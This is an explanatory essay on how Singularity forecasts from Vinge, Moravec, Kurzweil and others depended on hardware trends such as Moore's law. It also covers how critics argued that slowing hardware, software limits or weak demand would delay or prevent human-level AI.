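# Would slower hardware progress rule out the Singularity? How forecasters answered, 2010 to 2020

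## How predictions of a Singularity came to depend on hardware

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast or too strange to forecast. Many writers based their predicted dates for it on the price of computation, which had fallen at a steady exponential rate for decades. If that trend continued, a machine with the processing power of a human brain would eventually cost about as much as a personal computer, and these writers expected human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to follow. Between about 2004 and 2020, several of the hardware trends behind this expectation slowed. Some forecasters concluded that the predictions had failed. Others predicted later dates or replied that hardware had never been the main obstacle.

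### Singularity, intelligence explosion and transformative AI

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge is largely responsible for the present meaning of "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based that range largely on the growth curve of computer hardware.

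An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same again. Many writers treat this loop and the Singularity as the same thing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), took Good's loop to be the core meaning of the word, alongside a looser meaning of ever faster change with unpredictable results and a very strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes the explosion, which is the rapid growth in machine intelligence, from the Singularity, which is the break in human history that would result.

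Hardware can also be part of the feedback loop, in what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs do the engineering, each doubling takes two years of the AIs' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky published this version of the argument in a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the series early, and that an intelligence explosion could in principle happen without any gain in speed.

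After 2015 many forecasters turned to a different target, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A system that greatly sped up science would qualify even if it lacked many human abilities, and so would systems able to do, at similar cost, the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the comparison with the industrial revolution is vague, but Luke Muehlhauser's charts in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* give a sense of the intended size. They track six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and these measures changed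 far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

### Four trends under the name of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the expected rate to a doubling about every two years. Strictly, Moore's law is about transistor density, but people also use the name for three other trends.

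One of these is the power that each transistor uses. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so a chip of a given area draws about the same power however many transistors it holds. While this relationship, known as Dennard scaling, held, manufacturers could also raise the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) without overheating the chip, so individual processors got faster as density rose. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, which ended the easy gains in clock speed, but density kept rising. People use the name "Moore's law" loosely, which helps explain why the heads of Nvidia and Intel could disagree in September 2022 about whether it was dead.

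The remaining trend is price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and it is the only one of the four that enters most forecasts directly. To predict when a laboratory will be able to afford as much computation as a brain performs, a forecaster needs to know what computation costs. Density, power and clock speed matter to that prediction only insofar as they change the cost. Adding processors can make up for a stalled clock speed if the work can be split into parts that run in parallel, but if each step has to wait for the one before it, the speed of a single processor matters regardless of cost. Computation can also get cheaper while chips get more expensive. According to *Chip performance per dollar*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers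 roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

### The hardware argument

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, condensed the reasoning of several earlier authors into what he called the hardware argument:

1. Moore's law will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by some date, for example 2040.
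2. Once such processors are cheap, researchers will need at most three more decades to build an AI that matches people.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

The argument concludes that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070, though the dates are illustrative. The conference paper behind the post, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), gave a version with a lag of two decades and human-level AI before 2060. In both versions, the hardware trend is the only measured quantity, and the lag is the forecaster's guess. If cheap brain-level processors arrive ten years late and the lag stays the same, the forecast date also moves ten years later.

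Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and noted that critics usually attacked the lag instead, arguing that having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program an AI. Not everyone who expected an intelligence explosion relied on the argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made a case for expecting one and explicitly did not assume that Moore's law would continue.

The clearest early example comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function resembles that of known computer programs. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

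1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. As a check Moravec used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could bring about a thirtieth of his brainpower to bear on chess.

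The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit of volume as the retina, and that efficient programs can replace groups of neurons without simulating each cell. Moravec acknowledged that his figure was probably too low for simulating actual neurons.

To turn his estimate into a date, Moravec needed a price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one for work any person could do. Human-like machines would make economic sense, he argued, when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He put the price of 1 MIPS at $1,000 in 1990, so a $1,000 brain required a 100-million-fold gain, or between 26 and 27 doublings. The arrival date therefore depends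 heavily on the doubling time. Counting from 1990, a doubling every 12 months, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, would produce the machine around 2017, while 18 months would delay it to around 2030 and two years to around 2043. Moravec expected it before 2030.

The assumed budget matters as much as the trend does. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back on how his own forecasts had changed:

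| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

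Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over this period, while the amount he expected anyone to spend on a computer fell more than a millionfold. The smaller budget accounts for most of the delay between his first forecast and his last. In a commentary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts alongside Moravec's article (IEET (1998)), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of AI depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest computer available to any researcher. If it depends on the largest, a rich enough sponsor can bring AI years closer by paying for a bigger machine, and a forecast based only on the price of computation will give too late a date.

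Moravec's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. Google's TPU v6e has the best performance per dollar that Epoch AI lists, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. If an 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations, $1,000 worth of that chip performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, several times what he forecast. This comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was, because the chip does simple arithmetic in bulk and is not a general-purpose home computer.

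### Three meanings of "deal breaker"

A person who calls slower hardware progress a deal breaker for the Singularity may mean that it would prevent the Singularity, delay it, or change its form. Each claim depends on different assumptions.

Slower hardware progress would rule out the Singularity only if hardware leveled off permanently below what AI requires, and neither better programs nor larger budgets could make up the difference. Whether that is plausible depends largely on how much computation AI requires. On Moravec's estimate, the claim was hard to defend even when the slowdown began. By 2004, as he noted, several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second, and Virginia Tech had assembled one for about six million dollars. These machines were within a factor of ten of his estimate for the brain. Anyone who expects a permanent shortfall must therefore believe that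 the brain does far more computation than Moravec thought, a possibility that Vinge had taken seriously in 1993.

The claim that slower hardware progress would delay the Singularity is weaker than the claim that it would rule it out, but it still assumes that hardware is the bottleneck. Suppose brain-level computing would become cheap in 2040, but researchers will not find the right programs until 2060. A slowdown that moves the hardware date to 2055 would then cause no delay. If the programs would have been ready in 2035, the same slowdown would cause a delay of fifteen years. The actual delay may fall between these two, because researchers with faster machines can run more experiments and so may find the programs sooner.

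The claim that the event takes a different form assumes that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much spare computing power exists when the first human-level AI is built. Sandberg reasoned that if the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. Little computing power will be left to run more copies, so the explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If the software comes late, there will be far more computing power than the AI needs, which is called a hardware overhang. Its makers could then run many copies at once, or very fast ones, and the explosion could be sudden. By this reasoning, slower hardware progress makes the Singularity more gradual, because less spare capacity builds up while researchers look for the software.

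### Effective compute

All three claims turn on how far other things can stand in for cheaper hardware. Forecasters now handle this with a quantity called effective compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* it is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. Training computation is in turn the money spent times the computation each dollar buys, so that

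effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method reaches the same result with less computation. The factors multiply, as OpenAI observed of hardware and algorithms in its study of efficiency, so doubling any one has the same effect as doubling another. For example, a computer at half the price running a method that needs half the computation reaches the same result for a quarter of the money.

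Suppose, as an invented example, that some kind of AI needs a million times more effective compute than the largest project has today, which is about 20 doublings. Suppose also that price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years while spending stays flat.

| Invented case | Doublings supplied by each factor | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms both improve | 10 from hardware, 10 from algorithms | About 20 years |
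| Hardware improves at half speed | About 7 from hardware, 13 from algorithms | About 27 years |
| Hardware stops | 20 from algorithms | About 40 years |
| Hardware stops, spending rises a thousandfold | 10 from spending, 10 from algorithms | About 20 years |
| All three stop | None | Never |

If hardware stops improving entirely, the wait in this example doubles, but a thousandfold rise in spending cancels the delay. The gap becomes permanent only if every source of progress stops at the same time.

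The invented rates are modest by recent standards. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that the computation language models need for a given result halves every six to eight months. At a threefold gain per year, algorithms alone would close the invented gap in under 13 years. Spending has grown even faster at some companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much.

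Neither factor is as dependable as the formula suggests. A method that saves computation on today's models may do nothing for their successors, so multiplying the yearly gains can overstate progress over a decade. Spending growth is also limited. A thousandfold increase would raise the cost of a $1 million project to $1 billion, which a large company can pay, but a second would raise it to $1 trillion.

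## Vernor Vinge's scenarios in which hardware growth levels off

Vinge, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, also described what the world might look like if it never came. In a 1993 essay and in talks in 2005 and 2007, he listed a plateau in hardware among the signs of such a world. Unlike later critics, he thought hardware would level off mainly because software had failed.

### Chip design that nobody can automate

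In 1993 Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become intelligent, or large networks and their users might become intelligent together. People might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware. In comments from 2003, included in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

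Vinge reported that participants in an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed about how much hardware the AI route would need. Most accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of that power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by ten orders of magnitude.

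Vinge wrote that if that last group was right, "we might never see a Singularity". Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, so hardware that doubled every 18 months would close the gap in about 50 years, or by the early 2040s. The gap would therefore prevent a Singularity only if hardware stopped improving first. Vinge predicted that, if the group was right, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work on which further growth depended.

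Vinge did not explain what neurons have to do with chip design. The likeliest reading is that each generation of chips is more complex than the last, so designers need ever more capable software. If machine intelligence is far out of reach, that software never becomes good enough, and the work becomes too complex for the designers. Vinge expected the same plateau if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right, which supports this reading. Both had argued against the possibility of machine minds on grounds unrelated to computer speed. If either was right, faster chips would not have produced a mind anyway, and the plateau would result from the failure to build one.

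The weak step is the assumption that chip design needs something close to AI. In Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore recalled that Intel's 386 processor went through repeated iterations before the company could ship it. Intel then put a great deal of effort into its design tools, and afterwards it could predict fairly well when a new chip would be ready. The interviewer mentioned that people in the industry worried about whether such tools would scale, so Vinge was not alone in his concern. But transistor density kept rising well past the early 2000s, and engineers achieved this with design software that fell far short of human intelligence.

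### Failing software and falling demand

By 2003 Vinge thought his essay had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity. Engineers might build computers with enough raw power and still not know how to organise the parts into something that behaves intelligently. For that world he proposed a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance:

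maximum effectiveness of software = constant × log(hardware performance)

Suppose hardware performance rises a thousandfold, from 1,000 units to 1 million. Its logarithm goes from 3 to 6, so software can become twice as effective. To double software's effectiveness again, the logarithm has to reach 12, which takes a further millionfold improvement in hardware, to 1 trillion units. Vinge offered no data for this logarithmic law, but if anything like it held, customers would eventually have little reason to pay for faster machines.

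Vinge developed the idea in April 2005 at the annual conference of USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists. The abstract of his talk, *Possible Futures for Software* (Vinge 2005), listed three variables that would probably decide what software became: hardware improvement, success at managing large projects, and demand for secure computing. In the slides, he warned against trusting any single extrapolation, however sophisticated, and offered four scenarios, three of them based on different futures for Moore's law.

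| Scenario | What hardware growth does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Collapses | Semiconductors fail everywhere, and the society that depends on them fails too |
| Legacy Software Forever | Levels off | Programmers dig through old code or reinvent what it did |
| The Technological Singularity | Continues long enough | People create their superhuman successors |
| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Continues for at least a few years, though the scenario matches no particular curve | Computers make it possible to enforce laws everywhere |

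The Singularity scenario requires exponential growth only until the successors exist, so a later plateau would not affect it. Vinge considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future. He also noted that people had been predicting the end of Moore's law for at least ten years.

Vinge suggested two possible reasons why hardware growth might level off. Hardware engineers might run out of inventiveness, or programmers might be unable to manage complexity above a certain limit. Most of the symptoms he listed fit the second cause: programs that grow larger while delivering less, and enormous projects that fail. He thought these problems would eventually hold back physics and materials science, causing the hardware trends to flatten. In a September 2005 talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) added another symptom, that demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's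 law.

The fullest version came in February 2007, in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, a group in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he described a period without one that he named the "Age of Failed Dreams". It unfolds in roughly this order:

1. Organisations start ever larger software projects to exploit faster hardware. The projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and their sponsors walk away.
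2. Nobody can make proper use of more advanced chips, so demand for them falls.
3. Manufacturers slow their improvement schedules. Moore's law fails, even though there may be no evident physical barrier to further progress.
4. Research in materials science stagnates, partly because researchers no longer get new generations of computers to work with.
5. Strong AI does not arrive, and by then few people are surprised.

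In its summary of the talk, the foundation calls failing software the "main driver" and cites billion-dollar projects at the FBI, the air traffic control system and the US tax authority that had already failed to run. Vinge imagined ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity had gone.

A year later, Vinge described the same dependence more hopefully in *Signs of the Singularity*, a June 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that Moore's law could continue for some time if economic demand for better hardware did, and that this demand should last as long as programmers could exploit the new hardware.

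### A symptom or a cause

Other people expected physical limits to stall hardware first and trouble with software to follow, the reverse of Vinge's order in 2007. In September 2005 a reader commented on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a post on Crooked Timber, a blog run by academics. The reader wrote that manufacturers were moving to chips with several processors because improving a single processor brought smaller and smaller gains. Software for such chips would be much harder to write, the reader added, and some tasks cannot be split up at all. The reader took this as an early sign that Moore's law would slow and eventually stop.

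A hardware plateau is evidence of different problems depending on whether hardware or software fails first. If hardware hits a physical limit, the plateau threatens a Singularity directly, because there may be too little computing power to run the AI. If hardware stalls because software has failed, the lack of computing power is a secondary problem. Even if a subsidy restarted chip progress, programmers would still not know what to do with the chips.

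When hardware growth levels off, customers' behaviour shows whether they have lost interest in faster machines or engineers can no longer supply them in the usual way. If customers have lost interest, they buy fewer new machines or keep their old ones longer. If they still want more computing, they buy more processors, rewrite programs to run in parallel, or pay for specialised chips.

### Vinge's signs against the record

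Clock speeds stopped rising within a few years of the date Vinge had named in 1993. The cause was heat, after Dennard scaling broke down, rather than a failure to automate chip design or a shortage of buyers. Demand for computing did not fall afterwards. Manufacturers sold chips with more processors, and AI companies later bought specialised chips in enormous quantities.

A hardware plateau is much weaker evidence against a Singularity if it would have happened whether or not software failed. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that software will fail in the way Vinge feared. She thinks a plateau has an 80% chance of appearing if software fails and a 20% chance if it does not. On seeing a plateau, she should raise her estimate of failure from 50% to 80%. If she then learns that overheating would have caused the plateau in either case, her estimate should go back to 50%. The flattening of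 clock speeds is close to this second case.

Sustained demand for computing contradicts the particular chain of events Vinge described in 2007, in which manufacturers slow down because nobody can use what they make. It does not prove that software will succeed. People can want more computing for video and games without anyone getting closer to machine intelligence, and Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams includes extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment.

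Vinge also never said which hardware curve he meant, and only clock speed had clearly flattened by the mid-2000s. His later remarks suggest that he was watching total computing power. In March 2008 he told an interviewer that progress toward the Singularity had gone along without many great surprises, according to a transcript published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). At an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) pointed to petaflops computing (10¹⁵ operations per second) and judged that hardware still seemed on track with Moravec's projections. A petaflop is ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, although the machines that reached it cost far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind. A year later, in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, Ottinger (2011) asked whether he still expected the Singularity, and Vinge replied that computation and communication seemed to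 be "going like gangbusters". He still said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030.

Those remarks are consistent with Vinge's theory, but they also show how easily a forecaster can reconcile a sign with unfavorable evidence when he hasn't said how to measure it. If he had named clock speed as the measure in 1993, he would have had to explain why its flattening did not count.

A contributor to Edge (2013), an online forum for scientists and writers, declared that the Singularity would not happen because "all the symptoms are absent", including hardware accelerating beyond all hope of control. This misreads Vinge's forecast. In his 1993 essay, greater-than-human intelligence comes first and causes the runaway. Until then, Vinge required only that the existing hardware trend continue, so he would not have expected a runaway by 2013.

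Some of Vinge's other signs are more informative than the hardware curves. In 2005 and 2007 he predicted that simple, regular structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits would keep improving after other hardware had stalled. Something like this happened, with chips made of many identical arithmetic units getting faster while single processors improved slowly. Vinge had treated such hardware as a minor benefit, good for entertainment and for databases that nobody could properly exploit. But graphics chips, first built for games, became the machines researchers used to train neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples.

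In 2003 he had also suggested tracking progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel systems. He wrote that in a world without a Singularity, engineers would never master the biological models that might let them teach machines instead of programming them. By 2026 the leading AI systems were neural networks trained on large numbers of parallel processors. That is strong evidence against the software failure he described, and hardware of this kind kept improving after clock speeds had flattened. It does not show that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive by 2030, a deadline still about four years away.

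## Kurzweil's forecast and the critics who said the end of Moore's law would sink it

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known advocate of the Singularity, published a specific hardware curve with a formula and dates, which Vinge had not done. In 1999 he predicted that computers would match people by 2029, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the Singularity in 2045. Over the next fourteen years, several critics argued that the end of Moore's law would ruin forecasts of this kind. Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end, by 2019 at the latest, but he and the critics disagreed about what would come after it.

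### How price curves led to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured in instructions per second per $1,000 after inflation. A constant doubling time would have produced a straight line on his logarithmic graph, but the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. He fitted this formula to the data:

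calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023. The year is in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Kurzweil attributed the curve to feedback. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. He believed that all technology, and biological evolution before it, speeds up this way, and he called this the law of accelerating returns. In his model, speed per dollar (V) is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers (W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. This produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and adds to knowledge, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. But the model assumes that computing has no upper limit,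 so it can't be used to prove that. Kurzweil also never measured W, so his only evidence is the 49 machines.

To turn the curve into a date, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second,

which is 200 times Moravec's figure. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. He thought errors in the brain estimate mattered little, because on so steep a curve a factor of ten costs only a few years. That is true if speed per dollar doubles every year, when a factor of ten takes a little over three years. If it doubles every two years, the same error costs almost seven.

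Kurzweil did not claim that a fast enough computer would be intelligent. He called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected researchers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design. In the 2005 book, he expected both hardware and software to reach human level by the end of the 2020s. He reached 2045 by a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs roughly as follows:

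1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second of new capacity every year.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new capacity will be a billion times that of all human brains.
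5. A change that large will transform human capability so deeply that it counts as the Singularity.

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found the final step of Kurzweil's argument hard to justify. Adding the equivalent of all human brains every year in the early 2030s already sounds disruptive, and Kurzweil gave no clear reason to wait for a billion times as much.

The calculation also depends on very fast hardware progress. Kurzweil allowed roughly 12 to 15 years to go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, a billionfold gain that takes about 30 doublings, so speed per dollar would have to double every five or six months. If it doubled every year, the fourth step would come in the early 2060s, and if it doubled every 18 months, in the late 2070s. Ordinary exponential growth is therefore too slow for the 2045 date, which requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

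### The sixth paradigm

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that by 2019 transistor features would be only a few atoms wide and manufacturers would be unable to shrink them further. He did not expect this to stop the growth of computing, because Moore's law described only the fifth in a series of computing technologies, or "paradigms". Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had come before integrated circuits, and each time one technology reached its limits, another had replaced it.

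He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits. Chips were flat, while the brain makes up for very slow components by packing them in three dimensions and running them in parallel. His main candidate was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms that can serve as a circuit element. He calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also mentioned three-dimensional silicon, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing.

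In this theory, progress within each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then flattening. The next technology starts a new S-curve before growth stops, so the whole series keeps rising exponentially. In a piece written around 2002 or 2003 for the online forum Edge, Kurzweil added that researchers come under more pressure to create a successor as a technology nears its end. He therefore expected a slowdown in flat silicon and didn't count it as evidence against his forecast.

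His historical evidence for this is four replacements. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue, gives a fifth success a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. Even that figure assumes the next replacement will be about as hard as the earlier ones. A successor to silicon has to compete with an industry that has spent decades making silicon cheap, while the technologies that replaced relays or vacuum tubes faced no such competitor.

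### Critics of the hardware trend

The physicist Theodore Modis argued in "The Singularity Myth" that growth that looks exponential at first usually turns out to follow an S-curve. Among his examples, according to a student page, Stanford's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, were world population and oil production. The mathematics supports his warning. The simplest S-curve has the formula

size = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

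where k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the moment at which growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before that moment, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it has reached 10% of its ceiling it is only 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is behind by a single doubling. On a chart that covers a century of computing and many orders of magnitude, a missing doubling is hard to see. A close fit to an exponential therefore tells a forecaster very little about how far away the ceiling is.

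Kurzweil accepted that each separate technology follows an S-curve, but that doesn't fully answer Modis, because a chain of S-curves can also flatten if successors arrive late or bring smaller gains than their predecessors. Kurzweil agreed that matter and energy set some final limit, which he placed beyond the twenty-first century. The S-curve argument shows that exponential growth need not continue, but it doesn't establish when growth would flatten. Kurzweil's forecast could still be correct if that happened after 2045.

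Cannon (2011), in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*, quotes six obstacles from *Physics of the Future*, a book by the physicist and popular science writer Michio Kaku. The first was that advances in computing would begin to slow and might even stop around 2020 to 2025, so nobody could reliably calculate the speed of later computers. Cannon, who defended the Singularity, replied that this prediction was no better supported than the opposite one. The reply was weak, because Kurzweil himself had given a physical reason to expect transistors to stop shrinking at about the same time.

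Kaku's date was a much greater threat to Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 than to his forecast for 2029. If Kurzweil's curve had held until 2020 and all progress in price-performance had then stopped, a $1,000 computer would have been about 18 times slower than his estimate for the brain. A laboratory could still have bought the hardware needed for 2029 for about $18,000. The 2045 calculation would have failed, since it requires about 30 further doublings after the early 2030s. By 2026, when Kaku's window had closed, progress in shrinking transistors had slowed, as he predicted, but the computation a dollar buys was still rising.

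The economist John Quiggin did not base his criticism of Kurzweil on the end of Moore's law, though he is sometimes grouped with the critics who did. In *Singularity review repost*, a review from about 2005 that he reposted seven years later, he noted that industry plans covered only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. But he also passed on Moore's remark that industry plans had never extended further than that. He saw no noticeable slowdown and thought the appeal to Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously.

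Quiggin's doubt was about demand. If the price of computation halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and it becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and computing shrinks toward being a nearly free good that leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. Quiggin judged that the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price, was only slightly above one for computation. He also pointed to problems such as weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computation, so even exponentially cheaper hardware brings only steady gains.

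Quiggin's test does not depend on Moore's law, and later evidence about demand favours Kurzweil. AI companies responded to cheaper computation by multiplying their budgets. Anthropic, for example, increased its spending ninetyfold. It is less clear whether the whole economy will respond the same way.

The journalist John Markoff made the direct argument about hardware in the *New York Times*, a month after AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) argued that the idea of the Singularity rested on Moore's law, which seemed about to stall because transistors would soon consist of handfuls of atoms. He took this as further evidence that there would be "no quick path to thinking machines".

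A forecast date based only on Moore's law loses its support if the trend breaks. But losing a reason to expect AI early is not in itself a reason to expect it late, unless hardware is what holds AI back. Markoff had other grounds for a late date. Biologists still did not fully understand the basic mechanisms of intelligence, and AI researchers had often promised too much. In 1958, his own newspaper had reported a forecast that a thinking machine would take about a year and $100,000 to build.

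Eric Holloway went further and argued that AI itself would stop improving. johnnyb summarised his argument in *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, a January 2019 post on Slashdot, a technology news site. Holloway held that AI had gained more from Moore's law than from advances in AI methods. He argued that once chips stopped improving, further investment in AI would no longer be worth its cost. He called this point "peak AI" and expected it "perhaps soon". He concluded that there was no path to Kurzweil's Singularity and that unlimited self-improving AI was impossible.

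Even if Holloway was right about the past, his conclusion doesn't follow, because the point where investment stops paying is an economic limit that moves when budgets, methods or the value of the results change. One reader of the Slashdot summary observed that researchers could already rent as many graphics processors as they could use. Another thought Holloway had ignored every possible successor to silicon. AI systems improved greatly after 2019, so the peak did not come soon. One may still come later, but Holloway's argument gives no way to date it.

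### Paul Allen's objection about software

In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an objection in *MIT Technology Review* that would apply even if hardware kept improving on schedule. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers can get that software in three ways: by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

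His main reason was what he and Greaves called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, according to the passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*. Major insights arrive irregularly and can force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. Progress in brain science therefore need not accelerate just because progress in computing does.

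Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He said he had written the book specifically to answer critics who thought Moore's law would end, software was stuck or the brain was too complicated. According to AI Impacts, he answered the software criticism in the book by arguing that the resolution of brain-scanning tools and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and that working models soon followed the data.

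These trends do not establish Kurzweil's forecast, because a scanner with twice the resolution does not give scientists twice the understanding, and he never used progress in brain science to estimate how many years the software would take. Allen also left out the measurements his argument needed. He argued that progress was slow and that much work remained, but AI Impacts noted that without a measure of either, nobody could tell whether researchers would finish before 2045.

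Another defender, Cannon (2011), argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen had anticipated this argument, saying that even a perfect scan shows only where the parts are, while a working simulation also requires knowing how each part behaves.

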